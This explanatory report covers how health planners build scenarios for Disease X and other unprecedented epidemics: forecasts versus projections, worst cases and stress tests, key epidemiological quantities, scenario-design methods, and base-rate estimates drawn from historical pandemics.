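# Building and testing scenarios for Disease X and other unprecedented health emergencies

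## What a planning scenario is and why Disease X is hard to plan for

Disease X is a placeholder name that the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in February 2018. WHO's *Prioritizing diseases for research and development in emergency contexts* defines it as a serious international epidemic caused by "a pathogen currently unknown to cause human disease". Health ministries, hospitals and vaccine funders now plan for such an epidemic by writing scenarios, which describe a course of events under stated assumptions without claiming that it will happen. A scenario might set out how an infection spreads, how many people fall ill and how many need a hospital bed, so that planners can check whether there would be enough beds. For Disease X, they have to estimate these numbers without data from any cases.

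The name Disease X came from a WHO meeting in Geneva. In May 2015, WHO's member states had asked for a plan to shorten the wait between the start of an emergency and the first tests, drugs and vaccines against it. That plan, the R&D Blueprint, includes a short list of diseases that could cause an emergency and for which few medical tools exist. WHO's *2018 Annual review of diseases prioritized under the Research and Development Blueprint* (2018) describes how the meeting revised the list. More than 90 experts proposed candidates, and a committee scored eleven of them on 29 factors, including how easily they spread between people and how often they kill. The revised list had seven named entries plus Disease X, which has no score because the factors describe properties of an actual disease.

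WHO listed Disease X, a placeholder for an unknown pathogen, because it wanted "cross-cutting" preparedness, according to the agency's statement reproduced in Healio's *WHO prioritizes ‘Disease X’ in R&D blueprint* (2018). This means research that would be useful whichever pathogen turned up, such as work on a vaccine technology that manufacturers can quickly adapt to a new virus. Amesh Adalja, a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, says in Johns Hopkins' *Defining Disease X* that the idea also stops people from being "wedded to lists of prior pandemic pathogens, like influenza".

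COVID-19 arrived within two years, and some of the people around the Blueprint said at once that it was Disease X. The virologist Marion Koopmans of Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam wrote in *Cell* that the outbreak was "rapidly becoming the first true pandemic challenge that fits the Disease X category", a line quoted in The Week's *Is coronavirus disease X?*. Erasmus MC's *How Disease X, the epidemic-in-waiting, erupted in China* gives her reasons: the disease was new, it threatened the world and disrupted society, and doctors had to work out detection, treatment and prevention "on the fly". Peter Daszak, who chaired a session of the 2018 meeting, wrote that "Covid-19 is Disease X" in a column that ran in Nigeria as Daily Trust's *Welcome to the age of pandemics*.

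COVID-19 fits the idea of Disease X well but not perfectly, because the new virus came from a family already known to cause severe disease. WHO's 2018 list named SARS and MERS, both caused by coronaviruses, and the committee had also asked for a careful watch on other dangerous coronaviruses. WHO has since added COVID-19 to the list under its own name and kept Disease X there for the next unknown disease.

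### Forecast, projection, worst case, stress test

Pandemic plans contain four kinds of statement that look alike, and an invented outbreak helps to tell them apart. Suppose doctors in a port city, in a country of 10 million people, find 60 patients with an unexplained pneumonia, here called harbour fever. It spreads from person to person, with about four days between one round of infections and the next.

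A **forecast** states what its author expects to happen, preferably with probabilities. A forecast for harbour fever might give an 80% chance that hospitals will admit between 100 and 1,200 patients in the next eight weeks. The forecaster has to account for everything that could affect admissions, which includes guessing whether the ministry will close schools and whether frightened residents will stay at home anyway. After eight weeks, anyone can check the forecast against the actual number of admissions.

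A **scenario projection** is a model's estimate of what would happen if a stated set of conditions held. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario Design for Infectious Disease Projections*, distinguish projections from forecasts, which are unconditional, and say that modellers usually put no probability on a projection's conditions. Assume that 3% of people who fall ill with harbour fever need hospital care. If schools stay open and each patient infects 1.5 others, simple multiplication gives roughly 1,600 admissions within eight weeks. If schools close today and each patient infects 1.2 others, it gives about 130. If the ministry closes schools in week four, the true count will probably fall between the two, and neither projection will have been wrong. A newspaper that reports the 1,600 without its conditions is presenting a projection as a forecast.

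Modellers can make that conversion honestly, but Runge and colleagues explain that the scenarios must together cover the important uncertainties, and someone must estimate how likely each scenario is. Climate scientists projected warming along several emissions pathways without estimating how likely each pathway was.

A **reasonable worst-case scenario** is the worst version of a risk that planners judge plausible, after excluding extremes they consider highly unlikely. British officials base their national risk assessments on it. Guidance to departments, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), requires the scenario to be "challenging yet plausible" and based on appropriate background information. For harbour fever, officials might assume that nobody slows the spread and each case infects two others, so that 4 million people fall ill, 120,000 need hospital care and 40,000 die. They would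 exclude a version that spreads like measles and kills half its victims. Competent teams could disagree about which extremes are highly unlikely, because the cutoff is a matter of judgement.

Officials insist that the worst case is not a prediction, and the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA)'s *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) repeats the point. But its assessors also score the chance that each worst case will occur at least once in five years, which could lead readers to mistake it for a prediction. The chance that exactly 4 million people catch harbour fever and fall ill is close to nil, so the score only makes sense as the chance of an event of roughly that kind and size.

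A **stress test** checks whether a plan or system would cope with a stated severe scenario. Suppose a fifth of the 120,000 hospital patients in the harbour fever worst case arrive in the busiest week. That is 24,000 people, and the country's hospitals can free 5,000 beds, so they fail the test. This finding is about the hospitals, so it would hold even if harbour fever died out.

*Resilience testing in action* describes a real exercise in Finland, in which researchers gave national experts a hypothetical pandemic that mainly affected children and asked where the health system would give way. The weaknesses they found included unclear decision-making and doubts about how to protect the health workforce. A companion account, *A method for testing health system resilience*, calls for a shock that pushes the system to breaking point, which is a different standard from plausibility. A country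 with 25,000 free beds would get through the harbour fever worst case and would need a harsher scenario to find its breaking point.

### The numbers inside a scenario

Nearly every pandemic scenario uses a handful of quantities, two of which determine how fast the disease spreads. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune or taking precautions. Generation time is the average interval between a person's infection and the infections that person passes on. Because doctors cannot observe the moment of infection, they often measure the serial interval instead, which is the time between the start of symptoms in one patient and in someone that patient infected.

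Runge and colleagues use a small illustrative grid that combines an R0 of 2.2 or 3.0 with a serial interval of 3 or 4.5 days. If each combination starts from a single case and infections multiply by R0 once per serial interval for 30 days, the number of infections in the latest round is as follows.

| | Interval of 4.5 days | Interval of 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| R0 of 2.2 | about 190 | about 2,700 |
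| R0 of 3.0 | about 1,500 | about 59,000 |

The calculation ignores growing immunity and any response, so it suits only the opening weeks. In this example, cutting the generation time by a third speeds up growth in cases more than raising R0 from 2.2 to 3.0. Planners can't estimate how long hospitals have to prepare from a scenario that gives R0 but omits the generation time.

The symptomatic attack rate is the share of a population that falls ill during an epidemic. It depends loosely on R0. In the simplest model, where everyone mixes evenly and nothing slows the spread, the share of people who ever catch the infection, z, satisfies z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z). With R0 at 2, z is about 80%. If half of those infections cause symptoms, the attack rate is 40%, which gives the 4 million figure in the harbour fever worst case. This model tends to overestimate the attack rate because real populations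 mix unevenly and people change their habits when they are scared.

Severity needs more care because the ratio depends on its denominator. The infection fatality ratio is the share of all infections that end in death. For harbour fever, that is 40,000 out of 8 million, or 0.5%. The case fatality ratio counts only recognised cases. If doctors recognise all 4 million people who fall ill, it is 1%. If they test only the sickest million, and all the deaths occur in that group, it is 4%, even though the virus and the number of deaths are the same. Early in an outbreak, the case fatality ratio can be too high because doctors tend to find the gravest cases first, or too low because some of the patients already counted will die later.

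The share needing hospital care has the same weakness. The Cabinet Office, which runs Britain's National Risk Register, gives it as a share of symptomatic infections. For harbour fever, 3% of 4 million ill people is 120,000 patients. A planner who applied that 3% to all 8 million infections would order twice as many beds as needed.

### Too few pandemics, and no two alike

These quantities are hard to estimate for a future pandemic because there are so few past ones to learn from. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), in its *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), counts six major pandemics since the start of the twentieth century. That is about one every 21 years, but six events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If pandemics strike at random and at a steady rate, six in about 125 years gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of one a decade to one every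 57 years. The chance of at least one in the next five years would then be between 8% and 40%. Severity is even harder to estimate than frequency, because the total harm depends on the one or two largest events.

The six also had different causes, including influenza, HIV and a coronavirus. HIV spreads through blood and sex and still has no vaccine or cure. DHSC warns that no two pandemics are identical, "even if caused by the same pathogen", and that the groups they hit hardest differ each time.

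Going further back in history adds events, but the data are less reliable. Estimates of deaths in the sixth-century Plague of Justinian range from 30 to 50 million, and nobody counted infections. Even in 1918, doctors had no test for the influenza virus, which had not yet been isolated, so any infection fatality ratio for that pandemic has to be reconstructed.

Society has changed since past pandemics, in ways that both reduce and increase the risk. Hospitals now have intensive care, and laboratories can read a new virus's genome and start on a vaccine. But people travel more and live in larger cities, and farming and deforestation bring them closer to animals that carry unfamiliar viruses. DHSC cites evidence that pandemics have become more likely over the past century. If so, planners who estimate the frequency of pandemics from the whole historical record will underestimate it for the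 years ahead. The death rates of 1918 may also be too high for a country with antibiotics, or too low for one with many more old people.

These difficulties apply to any pandemic. Disease X adds another because planners do not know what kind of disease it will be, so they cannot be sure which variables belong in the scenario. With an influenza pandemic, they know the kind of event but not its size. Nobody can say when the next one will come or how many people it will kill, but planners know how influenza spreads, and governments stockpile antiviral drugs that may work against it. More data would narrow the range of estimates. Mosquitoes might carry Disease X, or people might pass it on for years before they feel ill. Either would call for different capabilities from a bad influenza pandemic, and a higher estimate of the hospital beds needed would not help.

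In 2026, UKHSA's assessors left Disease X out of their scoring because they did not think their method suited an entirely hypothetical threat. They expected it to resemble one of the scenarios they had written, but said they could not guarantee this. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), which uses a similar method, lists "disease X" first among its spotlight risks and assumes that half the population falls ill, with the caveat that the true share could be higher or lower. The Register reaches this estimate by starting from a respiratory pandemic and treating only its size as unknown. That is a sensible way to get a usable figure, but Disease X could spread by another route, which is why DHSC wants plans for all five main routes: respiratory, oral, touch, blood or sexual contact, and carriers such as mosquitoes.

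Planners can probably anticipate some features of Disease X. Adalja calls it an "unknown unknown" but expects a virus, most likely respiratory and quite possibly from an animal. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, says in *Disease X* that the most dangerous viruses come from about 25 families. WHO has also moved toward studying whole families. For its *Pathogens prioritization* (2024), more than 200 scientists reviewed 1,652 pathogens from 28 viral families and one core group of bacteria. Studying a family makes even its undiscovered members a known kind of threat, but this works only for families somebody has thought to study.

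Known diseases can also cause surprises. Anthony Fauci, then head of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, said in 2018 that what hits us is usually something we did not anticipate. His examples were Zika and an Ebola outbreak that reached cities, though scientists had known both viruses for decades. In *Beyond the Unknown*, Christofferson and Cormier (2022) use cases like these to argue that plans centered on Disease X are too narrow and overlook known but neglected diseases. They propose "Disease f(x)" instead, which treats an outbreak as a function of many variables. The criticism is a little unfair to WHO, whose list includes named diseases alongside Disease X, but it is sound advice for scenario writers, because the route of spread, speed, severity and setting shape a scenario much more than the pathogen's name does.

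Planners get those values from three sources. They use past outbreaks to judge what features a new one might have and how often such events occur. They extrapolate from a curve fitted to the sizes of recorded epidemics to estimate the chance of one larger than any on record. Where there are no relevant data, they ask specialists for numerical judgements, with the uncertainty stated.

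## Deciding what the scenarios are for and what range they must cover

Planners have to decide which of these values they need before they look up or estimate any. A ministry weighing school closures needs different scenarios from a hospital working out how many nurses to train, even when both are preparing for the same disease. Runge and colleagues compare choosing scenarios to designing an experiment. Each scenario, like a treatment, differs from the others in one or two factors, and modellers hold the rest constant so they know what caused any difference in the results.

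Scenario axes are the factors that differ between scenarios. A decision axis is a factor that someone can at least partly control, such as which age groups to vaccinate. An uncertainty axis is a factor outside the decision-maker's control that could change the outcome, such as how easily a virus spreads. The same factor can be either, depending on who is using the scenarios. For example, whether to recommend a vaccine is a decision for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) but an uncertainty for a hospital.

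### Six purposes

Runge and colleagues give six purposes for a set of scenarios. In a decision-making set, every axis is a decision, so the scenarios compare actions officials could take. A value-of-information set has at least one decision axis and one uncertainty axis, so officials can see whether their best option depends on something they do not yet know.

The other four purposes vary only uncertainties, and their grids can look identical. Sensitivity analysis shows which unknown affects the results most. The earlier grid of R0 and serial intervals, for example, suggests that researchers facing a new disease should measure the serial interval early. Situational awareness gives officials and the public an idea of what may be coming. Early in an outbreak, doctors might have rough estimates of how severe the disease is and how many people have some immunity from related infections. Modellers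 would take a high and a low value of each, often from the ends of an 80% to 95% confidence interval, and hospitals could prepare for the range of results.

Horizon scanning covers plausible extremes beyond those intervals, in the hope that people will prepare for a surprise or think of a new response to it. In forecasting, modellers assign each scenario a probability and update it as evidence comes in.

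Most work on Disease X is horizon scanning, because forecasting an undiscovered disease is hard when nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities. But a government planning for Disease X usually also has a decision to make, such as how many masks to store, and it would learn more by varying that decision across its scenarios.

### When scenarios can change a choice

Runge and colleagues use six scenarios to illustrate a scenario set for value of information analysis. Officials can take a measure nowhere, in one of three candidate places, or everywhere, and each option is paired with a low and a high R0. The key result is whether the ranking of the three options changes with R0. Their example has no results, so those below are invented for harbour fever.

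Suppose that closing schools throughout the epidemic cuts the spread by a quarter. The port region holds 4 million of the country's 10 million people, and each region has its own separate epidemic. As before, half of infections cause symptoms and 3% of people who fall ill need hospital care. Say officials agree that a national closure is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 30,000 admissions, and a closure in the port region only if it prevents at least 12,000. For each closure option, the table adds the matching threshold to the admissions that the simple attack-rate formula predicts, so the lowest figure in each column marks the best option.

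| Schools closed | R0 of 1.3 | R0 of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 63,000 | 134,000 |
| Port region only | 50,000 | 138,000 |
| Everywhere | 30,000 | 144,000 |

If R0 is 1.3, closing every school is the best option, because it brings the reproduction number just below 1 and the epidemic dies out. If R0 is 2.5, it is the worst option, because the reproduction number stays at about 1.9, most people catch harbour fever anyway, and the closure prevents only about 20,000 admissions.

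If officials think the two values of R0 are equally likely, closing everywhere is the best choice, with an average of 87,000 admissions. If they knew R0 before choosing, the average would fall to 82,000. Knowing R0 would therefore prevent about 5,000 admissions on average, and a study is not worth waiting for if the delay would cause more than that.

The result depends heavily on the values chosen for the axis. With R0 at 1.3 and 1.8, closing everywhere would win in both columns, and officials might conclude that R0 did not matter. The best option changes at an R0 of about 2.1, so a set that stops short of it cannot show the change. (The sums also leave out the benefit of spreading patients over more weeks, which is often the main reason to close schools in a fast epidemic, so they are no guide to whether schools should close.)

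### What the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked

The largest set of real examples comes from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub. The Hub worked closely with public health agencies and, from December 2020, asked several modelling teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths under the same scenarios. Most rounds had four scenarios, made by crossing two axes with two values each. Runge and colleagues, who drew on the Hub's internal notes, sorted its first 17 rounds by purpose.

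| Purpose | Rounds | Example of the axes |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 6 | Vaccinating children aged 5 to 11; a hypothetical new variant |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Severity of the Omicron variant; its ability to escape immunity |
| Decision making | 3 | Vaccination; distancing and masks |
| Sensitivity analysis | 1 | How fast immunity wanes; how much protection remains |
| Horizon scanning | 1 | Waning immunity; a hypothetical new variant |
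| Forecasting | 0 | |

They sorted the axes into decisions and uncertainties afterwards and found it difficult, partly because an axis could move from one category to the other during the pandemic. In the first four rounds they counted vaccination and distancing as decisions, because agencies were still working out how hard to push them. By May 2021 the agencies seemed resigned to whatever the public chose to do, so the same two factors became uncertainties. The category also depended on the audience. A hospital manager could not have used a round to choose between policies, as the CDC could, but only to estimate how many staff to expect to need.

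The uncertainty did not change the preferred option in any of the six value of information rounds. Runge and colleagues call this a relief for decision-makers but wonder whether the Hub had picked the uncertainties most relevant to the decisions. Another possibility, suggested by the harbour fever example, is that the values on an axis were too close together to reach the point where the choice changes.

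The choice of outcomes may also have played a part. The teams projected cases, admissions and deaths, and in most of the six rounds the options were more vaccination or less. More vaccination will nearly always look better on those measures, whatever the virus does. It could look worse only if the comparison also counted drawbacks, such as the money or nurses' time it requires. Planners who want to know whether a choice is safe therefore need to include anything that might count against the option they favour.

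Only one of the Hub's 17 rounds was horizon scanning. That is reasonable in the middle of a pandemic, when officials have urgent questions about a virus they can study. Planners for Disease X have no virus to study, so they must first decide what kind of pathogen to imagine.

### Three ways to represent a pathogen nobody has seen

Some planners write one generic scenario and leave the pathogen unnamed. *Pandemic*, the UK Cabinet Office's entry in the National Risk Register, describes a "respiratory pandemic with an unassumed transmission route". The phrase is puzzling because respiratory is already a route. It may mean that officials left open whether the infection travels in droplets, in finer airborne particles or on people's hands. They based the scenario on an influenza-like illness and list a new coronavirus, a new enterovirus and a new sexually transmitted infection as variations, without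 giving figures for any of them.

A generic scenario costs little to produce, and it gives hospitals, schools and transport companies the same numbers to plan with. The UK Cabinet Office chose a respiratory disease for its scenario because experts, judging by the pandemics since 1900, consider it the most likely cause of the next one. But at least one of the six pandemics that Britain counts in that period, HIV, was not respiratory. The generic scenario helps little with diseases that spread in other ways, since a town that has stockpiled masks would still have no plan for killing mosquitoes.

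UKHSA expects Disease X to resemble one of its scenarios, so it relies on the nearest named pathogen rather than scoring Disease X itself. Its assessment contains 22 risks, 19 of them infections sorted by route of spread. The assessors gave no detailed reason for leaving Disease X unscored, but it was probably a lack of evidence. They estimate how likely a scenario is from past events, expert judgement, models and the state of vaccines and tests, and there is little or none of this for a disease that nobody has seen.

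Basing a scenario on a known disease helps doctors picture the patients and provides real data on how long people stay in hospital. But it works only if the list contains a good match. A new respiratory virus would probably resemble one of UKHSA's influenza or coronavirus pandemic scenarios. For infections that spread through blood or sex, the assessment has just two scenarios, drug-resistant gonorrhoea and falling hepatitis B vaccination among people who inject drugs. Both involve a familiar disease that existing measures no longer control. Neither would have prepared anyone for HIV, which spread unnoticed for years and for which doctors at first had no test or treatment. The assessment also covers only sudden events in the next five years, so it could exclude an epidemic that builds slowly.

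The remaining approach is to plan by category, which can be a route of spread or a family of viruses. Every infection has to reach people somehow, so a list of routes leaves fewer gaps than a list of diseases. Each route also corresponds to particular measures a health service would take. Britain's approach covers five routes, but most of the planning so far is for the respiratory route. DHSC tested a draft respiratory plan in a national exercise, and in 2026 it is leading work to adapt that plan to the other four routes by adding measures such as insect control or cleaning up contaminated food and water. UKHSA's reviews of which protective measures work also started with the respiratory route, with the others to follow. DHSC is also drafting a bill, due by March 2027, that would let ministers choose the emergency powers that suit a particular disease.

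A disease's transmission route is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. UKHSA classes both mpox and Ebola under contact transmission, although Ebola is far deadlier. A scenario based on a transmission route therefore needs values for speed and severity from another source.

WHO developed its family approach for a different purpose, to decide where to spend research money. For its 2024 review, it set up a separate group of experts for each viral family and one for bacteria. The members answered questions independently, saw an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and then met to agree on recommendations. They rated each family's risk of causing an international emergency, and rated 11 viral families and the bacteria as high risk. They also named two kinds of pathogen for researchers to study. Priority pathogens are known threats, and prototypes were chosen to represent their families so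 that what scientists learn about them will help with related pathogens.

WHO acknowledges that experts tend to search where they already have data, so it recommends some research on every pathogen family, however low its rating. This looks wise, given that the family that includes HIV received only a medium rating. WHO's *R&D roadmaps for pathogen families to reduce uncertainty about the next pandemic* (2026) then announced research plans for ten viral families and a group of bacteria. Influenza's family is not among the ten, presumably because other programmes already cover it.

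The ratings deserve some caution. *Scoping review on the prioritisation of high-consequence infectious pathogens for research preparedness* (Pulik, Sadler and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 exercises that ranked dangerous pathogens, including WHO's, and found none of the methods clear enough for others to reproduce. A final discussion among the experts tended to override the scores, and the published accounts did not make clear how those discussions worked. Only two of the 13 mentioned Pathogen X or an unknown agent.

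Knowing a new virus's family helps a vaccine developer more than a hospital manager. The coronavirus family, for example, includes causes of the common cold as well as MERS, so it tells a hospital manager little about how ill patients will be. The route of spread is probably the best starting point for a planning scenario, because it determines which equipment and staff a country needs. Planners can then vary speed and severity within each route and take details, such as the length of a hospital stay, from the most similar known disease. A generic scenario remains useful for work that hardly depends on the route, such as keeping services running when many staff are ill.

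### Generating many scenarios and keeping a few

Even a few factors produce more combinations than anyone can use. Planners have several methods for producing combinations systematically and discarding most of them.

A morphological box is a grid in which each column is a factor and the cells below it are its possible states. A scenario consists of one cell from every column. WHO and the consultancy Arup built a box with 20 factors, each with three to five states, for *Imagining the future of pandemics and epidemics* (2022). The factors ranged from how easily the virus spreads to trust in public institutions, and the scenarios looked three to five years ahead. A box of that size allows about 850 billion combinations.

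To narrow down the combinations, the team scored how well each state fitted with every state in the other columns, about 3,000 pairs for a grid this size. Scores ran from −3 for states that conflict to +3 for states that reinforce each other. Software then used the scores to find consistent combinations. Far too many remained, so the team chose four by judgement and named them after popular songs. "Happy Days" is the good outcome, and "Heartbreak Hotel" has a second pandemic on top of COVID-19.

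The scoring removes implausible combinations, but it can also remove unexpected ones that could happen. The team's example of a poor fit is a virus that spreads more easily while vaccines remain highly effective. Yet a virus can become more infectious while a vaccine still prevents most severe illness. Planners who discard every combination that seems odd could lose the ones they most need for an unprecedented event.

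WHO gave the four scenarios no probabilities and wanted readers to treat them as equally likely. But the figures that Arup prepared to go with them label one scenario "upside", one "central" and two "downside", and readers will naturally take the central one as the expected one. The labels also suggest that the 20 factors had been reduced to a single scale from good to bad.

More seriously for Disease X, none of the box's columns covers the route of spread. In "Heartbreak Hotel", new strains of Zika, which mosquitoes carry, make the measures against COVID-19 useless. The box could not have produced that detail, which was added when the story was written. A box for Disease X would need a column for the route of spread, and probably one for how long people are infectious before they feel ill.

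The Oxford scenario planning approach also avoids probabilities, but it depends much more on conversation. In *Medical and Social Scientists as Strategic Advisors*, Paparella, Elahi and colleagues describe how GloPID-R, a coalition of 29 research funders, used it in 2021 to decide what to fund next. With the help of facilitators, eight scientists considered almost 50 factors and settled on two axes: how closely countries would collaborate on research, and how strongly climate change would affect infectious disease. They wrote three scenarios for 2030, imagined themselves in each, and asked which funding decisions from 2021 to 2023 would seem wise in hindsight.

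The scientists then separated the recommendations that made sense in every scenario from those that made sense only in some. This sorting is the most useful part for Disease X, because planners can act on the first group immediately without agreeing which future is likely. The choice of axes is more doubtful, because a coalition of research funders has some control over international research collaboration, so by Runge's distinction that axis was at least partly a decision. Treating it as an uncertainty could lead the funders to prepare for a lack of collaboration that they could have helped to prevent.

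There is little independent evidence that the exercise improved the funding decisions. Paparella and colleagues report that some of the scientists thought three of the issues, including poorer countries' rights to data and inventions, might not have come up without it. But the article was written mostly by people who had run the exercise or taken part in it, and nobody tried another method on the same question for comparison.

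Robust decision making works in the opposite direction, starting with a plan and looking for the conditions that would make it fail. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it for problems where experts cannot agree on probabilities. They run a plan through a computer model thousands of times, varying the uncertain values each time, and mark every run in which the plan misses its goal. In a step called scenario discovery, they search the marked runs for the few conditions that the failures share, and those conditions become the scenario. The planners then change the plan and run it again, looking for a version that does acceptably in a wide range of futures, even if another would do better in the expected one.

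Harbour fever is simple enough for this to be done by hand. The country can free 5,000 hospital beds. The calculation again assumes that half of infections cause symptoms and that a fifth of all patients arrive in the busiest week. R0 varies from 1.3 to 3, and the share of ill people who need hospital care varies from 0.1% to 5%. The beds run out at any R0 in this range if that share is above 1.2%, and never run out if it is below 0.5%. R0 makes a difference only in the narrow band between. A planner who assumed that speed was the main danger, and wrote a slow scenario and a fast one with the same severity, would miss that severity mostly determines whether the beds run out.

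Analysts judge a discovered scenario by its density, the share of runs inside it that are failures, and its coverage, the share of all failures that it contains. The scenario "more than 1.2% need hospital care" has a density of 100%, but it leaves out the failures that occur between 0.5% and 1.2%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% raises coverage to 100%, but it also includes some runs in which the hospitals cope. There is no correct threshold, but a planner with a small budget might accept the narrower scenario to be sure that the money is spent on a real weakness.

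The main limit of robust decision making is that the computer can search only the possibilities in its model. A model of a respiratory epidemic could run a million times without producing a mosquito-borne disease. For Disease X, people need to set the range first, with a list of transmission routes or a morphological box, then use scenario discovery to find which differences within that range matter to a plan.

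### Does a large set cost too much staff time?

Health departments may worry that they lack time for this work, and few figures exist on how long it takes. Runge and colleagues report that designing a round of Hub scenarios took between 3 and 86 days, with a median of 32.5. Those figures include the wait between meetings, so the hours of work could have been far fewer. The GloPID-R scientists met for three workshops of three hours each over seven weeks, which took about 72 hours of their combined time, not counting interviews, surveys, later meetings and the facilitators' work. Paparella and colleagues present this as a frugal version and advise further rounds to develop the scenarios. Even so, the exercise suggests that a small group can produce a usable first set within two months, during an emergency.

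The objection gets stronger as the number of factors grows. Five factors with two values each make 32 scenarios, and every modelling team has to run them all. The Hub kept its sets small by merging factors. For the Omicron variant, the three unknowns were how severe it was, how easily it spread and how well it escaped immunity, which would have made eight scenarios. The designers cut these to four by pairing easier spread with weaker escape, and slower spread with stronger escape.

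Merging factors keeps the set of scenarios small but hides the effect of each factor. In an early 2021 round, the Hub combined distancing, masks and vaccine supply into one optimistic package and one pessimistic one. The results could show how much the whole package mattered, but not how much each part contributed. The next round put vaccination and the other measures on separate axes. If the main question had been which measure to fund, the smaller set would not have answered it.

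Runge and colleagues accept that once an outbreak has begun, there may be time only for a few simple scenarios run on stripped-down models. This is a reason to do the design work beforehand. They ask whether modellers could keep templates ready for each stage of an epidemic, starting with one that puts rough limits on the unknowns and tests simple measures. Planners could prepare such a template for each route of spread and fill in the values when Disease X appears.

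Planning for a scenario probably takes more work than writing it, because each one a government adopts may need its own plan, exercises and updates. Planners can reduce this work by dropping any scenario that would not change what they do. If two diseases would need the same beds, masks and staff, one scenario can cover both. For a new route of spread, staff can adapt an existing plan, as DHSC is doing, and should need to write only the parts that differ.

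## Using past outbreaks as analogues

Planners use past outbreaks in two ways. They count them to estimate a base rate, which is how often pandemics have occurred in a given period. They also borrow features from them, such as which age groups died or how many waves arrived, to describe a disease that has no data yet. These uses need different lists of outbreaks. A count needs a complete record over a fixed period, even if historians know little about each event, because missing one pandemic makes the count wrong. For borrowing, one well-documented outbreak can be enough if it resembles the new disease in the feature that matters.

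### The record since 1889

The list below comes from the *Module 1 report* (2024), the first findings of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett. SARS, MERS and Ebola are near-pandemics, large outbreaks that did not spread worldwide.

| Began | Event | Deaths worldwide | Case fatality ratio | Widespread infection without symptoms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | "Russian flu" (influenza or a coronavirus) | 1 million | 0.1–0.28% | Probably |
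| 1918 | Influenza | 50 million | 2.5–10% | Yes |
| 1957 | Influenza | 1.1 million | 0.017–0.1% | Yes |
| 1968 | Influenza | 2 million | 0.1–0.2% | Yes |
| 1977 | Influenza | 700,000 | Under 0.1% | Yes |
| 1981 | HIV/AIDS | 40 million | About 99% if untreated | Yes |
| 2002 | SARS | 774 | 9.6% | No |
| 2009 | Influenza | 284,000 | 0.01–0.02% | Yes |
| 2012 | MERS | 866 | 34.3% | Not at first |
| 2013 | Ebola in West Africa | 11,310 | 62.9% | No |
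| 2019 | COVID-19 | 22 million | 0.67–1.18% of all infections | Yes |

These figures use different counting methods. The 22 million for COVID-19 is an estimate of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal period. *Confronting the known unknown* (Xiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that WHO had recorded only about 7.1 million by April 2026. The gap is proportionally wider for the 2009 pandemic, with 284,000 estimated deaths against 18,449 official ones. The 62.9% ratio for Ebola presumably covers only patients whose outcome doctors recorded, since 11,310 deaths among 28,616 cases is 40%.

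The death toll of even the most famous pandemic is uncertain. Death records suggest that influenza killed between 257,000 and 481,000 people in Japan in 1918–19. *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan* (Chandra, 2013) used population counts from each prefecture and found a loss of about 2 million people, four to eight times as many. Some of that loss could be births that never happened, but the higher figure would bring Japan into line with the rest of Asia.

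### How often pandemics come

Before COVID-19, British officials estimated the frequency of influenza pandemics by counting them. The officials who wrote the Department of Health and Social Care's *Influenza-type Disease Pandemic* (2024), a risk assessment that the Inquiry released years later, counted three in the twentieth century and four in the previous 100 years, and put the risk at 3–4% a year. In an earlier assessment, the Department of Health's *Pandemic Influenza* (2024), officials turned three milder pandemics in a hundred years into a 15% chance over five years. (Multiplying 3% by five slightly overstates it, because two pandemics could fall in the same five years. The exact figure is 14%.)

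Three pandemics are even weaker evidence than the six that DHSC counts. The earlier estimate assumed that pandemics strike at random and at a steady rate r, which statisticians call a Poisson model. Under this model, the chance of at least one pandemic in t years is 1 − e^(−rt). Many values of r could have produced three pandemics in a century. To find the plausible ones, an analyst can start with a prior, a spread of belief about r before looking at the data, and update it with the count. The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice for analysts who want the data to dominate, and here it in effect adds half an event to the count. The updated belief is a gamma distribution with shape 3.5 and rate 100, and its middle 95% runs from about 0.8% to 8% a year.

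Over five years, that is a chance of between 4% and 33%, which spans three of the likelihood bands in Britain's National Risk Register (1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%). Averaging over the whole distribution gives 16%, which is useful in a calculation that needs one number. But a planner who records only the 16% loses the count's most important result, which is how uncertain the probability is.

The answer also moves with the definition of a pandemic and the years chosen. The table applies the same method to different counts.

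| What counts | Years | Events | Rate a year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza pandemics, as officials counted them | 1900–1999 | 3 | 0.8–8% | 4–33% |
| The same, with 1977 added | 1900–1999 | 4 | 1.4–9.5% | 7–38% |
| Influenza as deadly as 1918 | 1918–2017 | 1 | 0.1–4.7% | 0.5–21% |
| Any pandemic with a million deaths or more | 1889–2025 | 6 | 1.8–9% | 9–36% |
| Any pandemic | 1889–1975 | 4 | 1.6–11% | 7–42% |
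| Any pandemic | 1976–2025 | 4 | 2.7–19% | 13–61% |

Starting the count in a pandemic year, such as 1889, biases the rate upwards. Starting the million-death count a year later would lower its five-year range to 7–33%.

In the last two rows, the pandemic rate for the past 50 years is nearly double the earlier one, but the ranges overlap so much that we can't tell from the count whether pandemics are becoming more common. Changes in travel, farming and land use are better reasons to expect more of them.

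Counts of past outbreaks are least reliable for the severe events that worst-case scenarios describe. In the Department of Health's *Influenza type disease (pandemic)* (2024), officials gave a pandemic as deadly as 1918 a 1 in 20 chance over five years, based on one event in a century. Counting back a hundred years from 2026 would exclude 1918 and give an estimate of zero, even though influenza itself had not changed.

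Department of Health officials found no example in recent history of an influenza pandemic that killed more than 10% of patients, and put the chance of one at no more than 1 in 200 over five years. To be 95% sure of that limit from past outbreaks alone, they would need about 3,000 years of records without such a pandemic, so the figure is a judgement, though it may be a good one. Disease X need not be influenza, and recent history does include another disease that was this deadly, since HIV killed nearly everyone it infected until treatment arrived.

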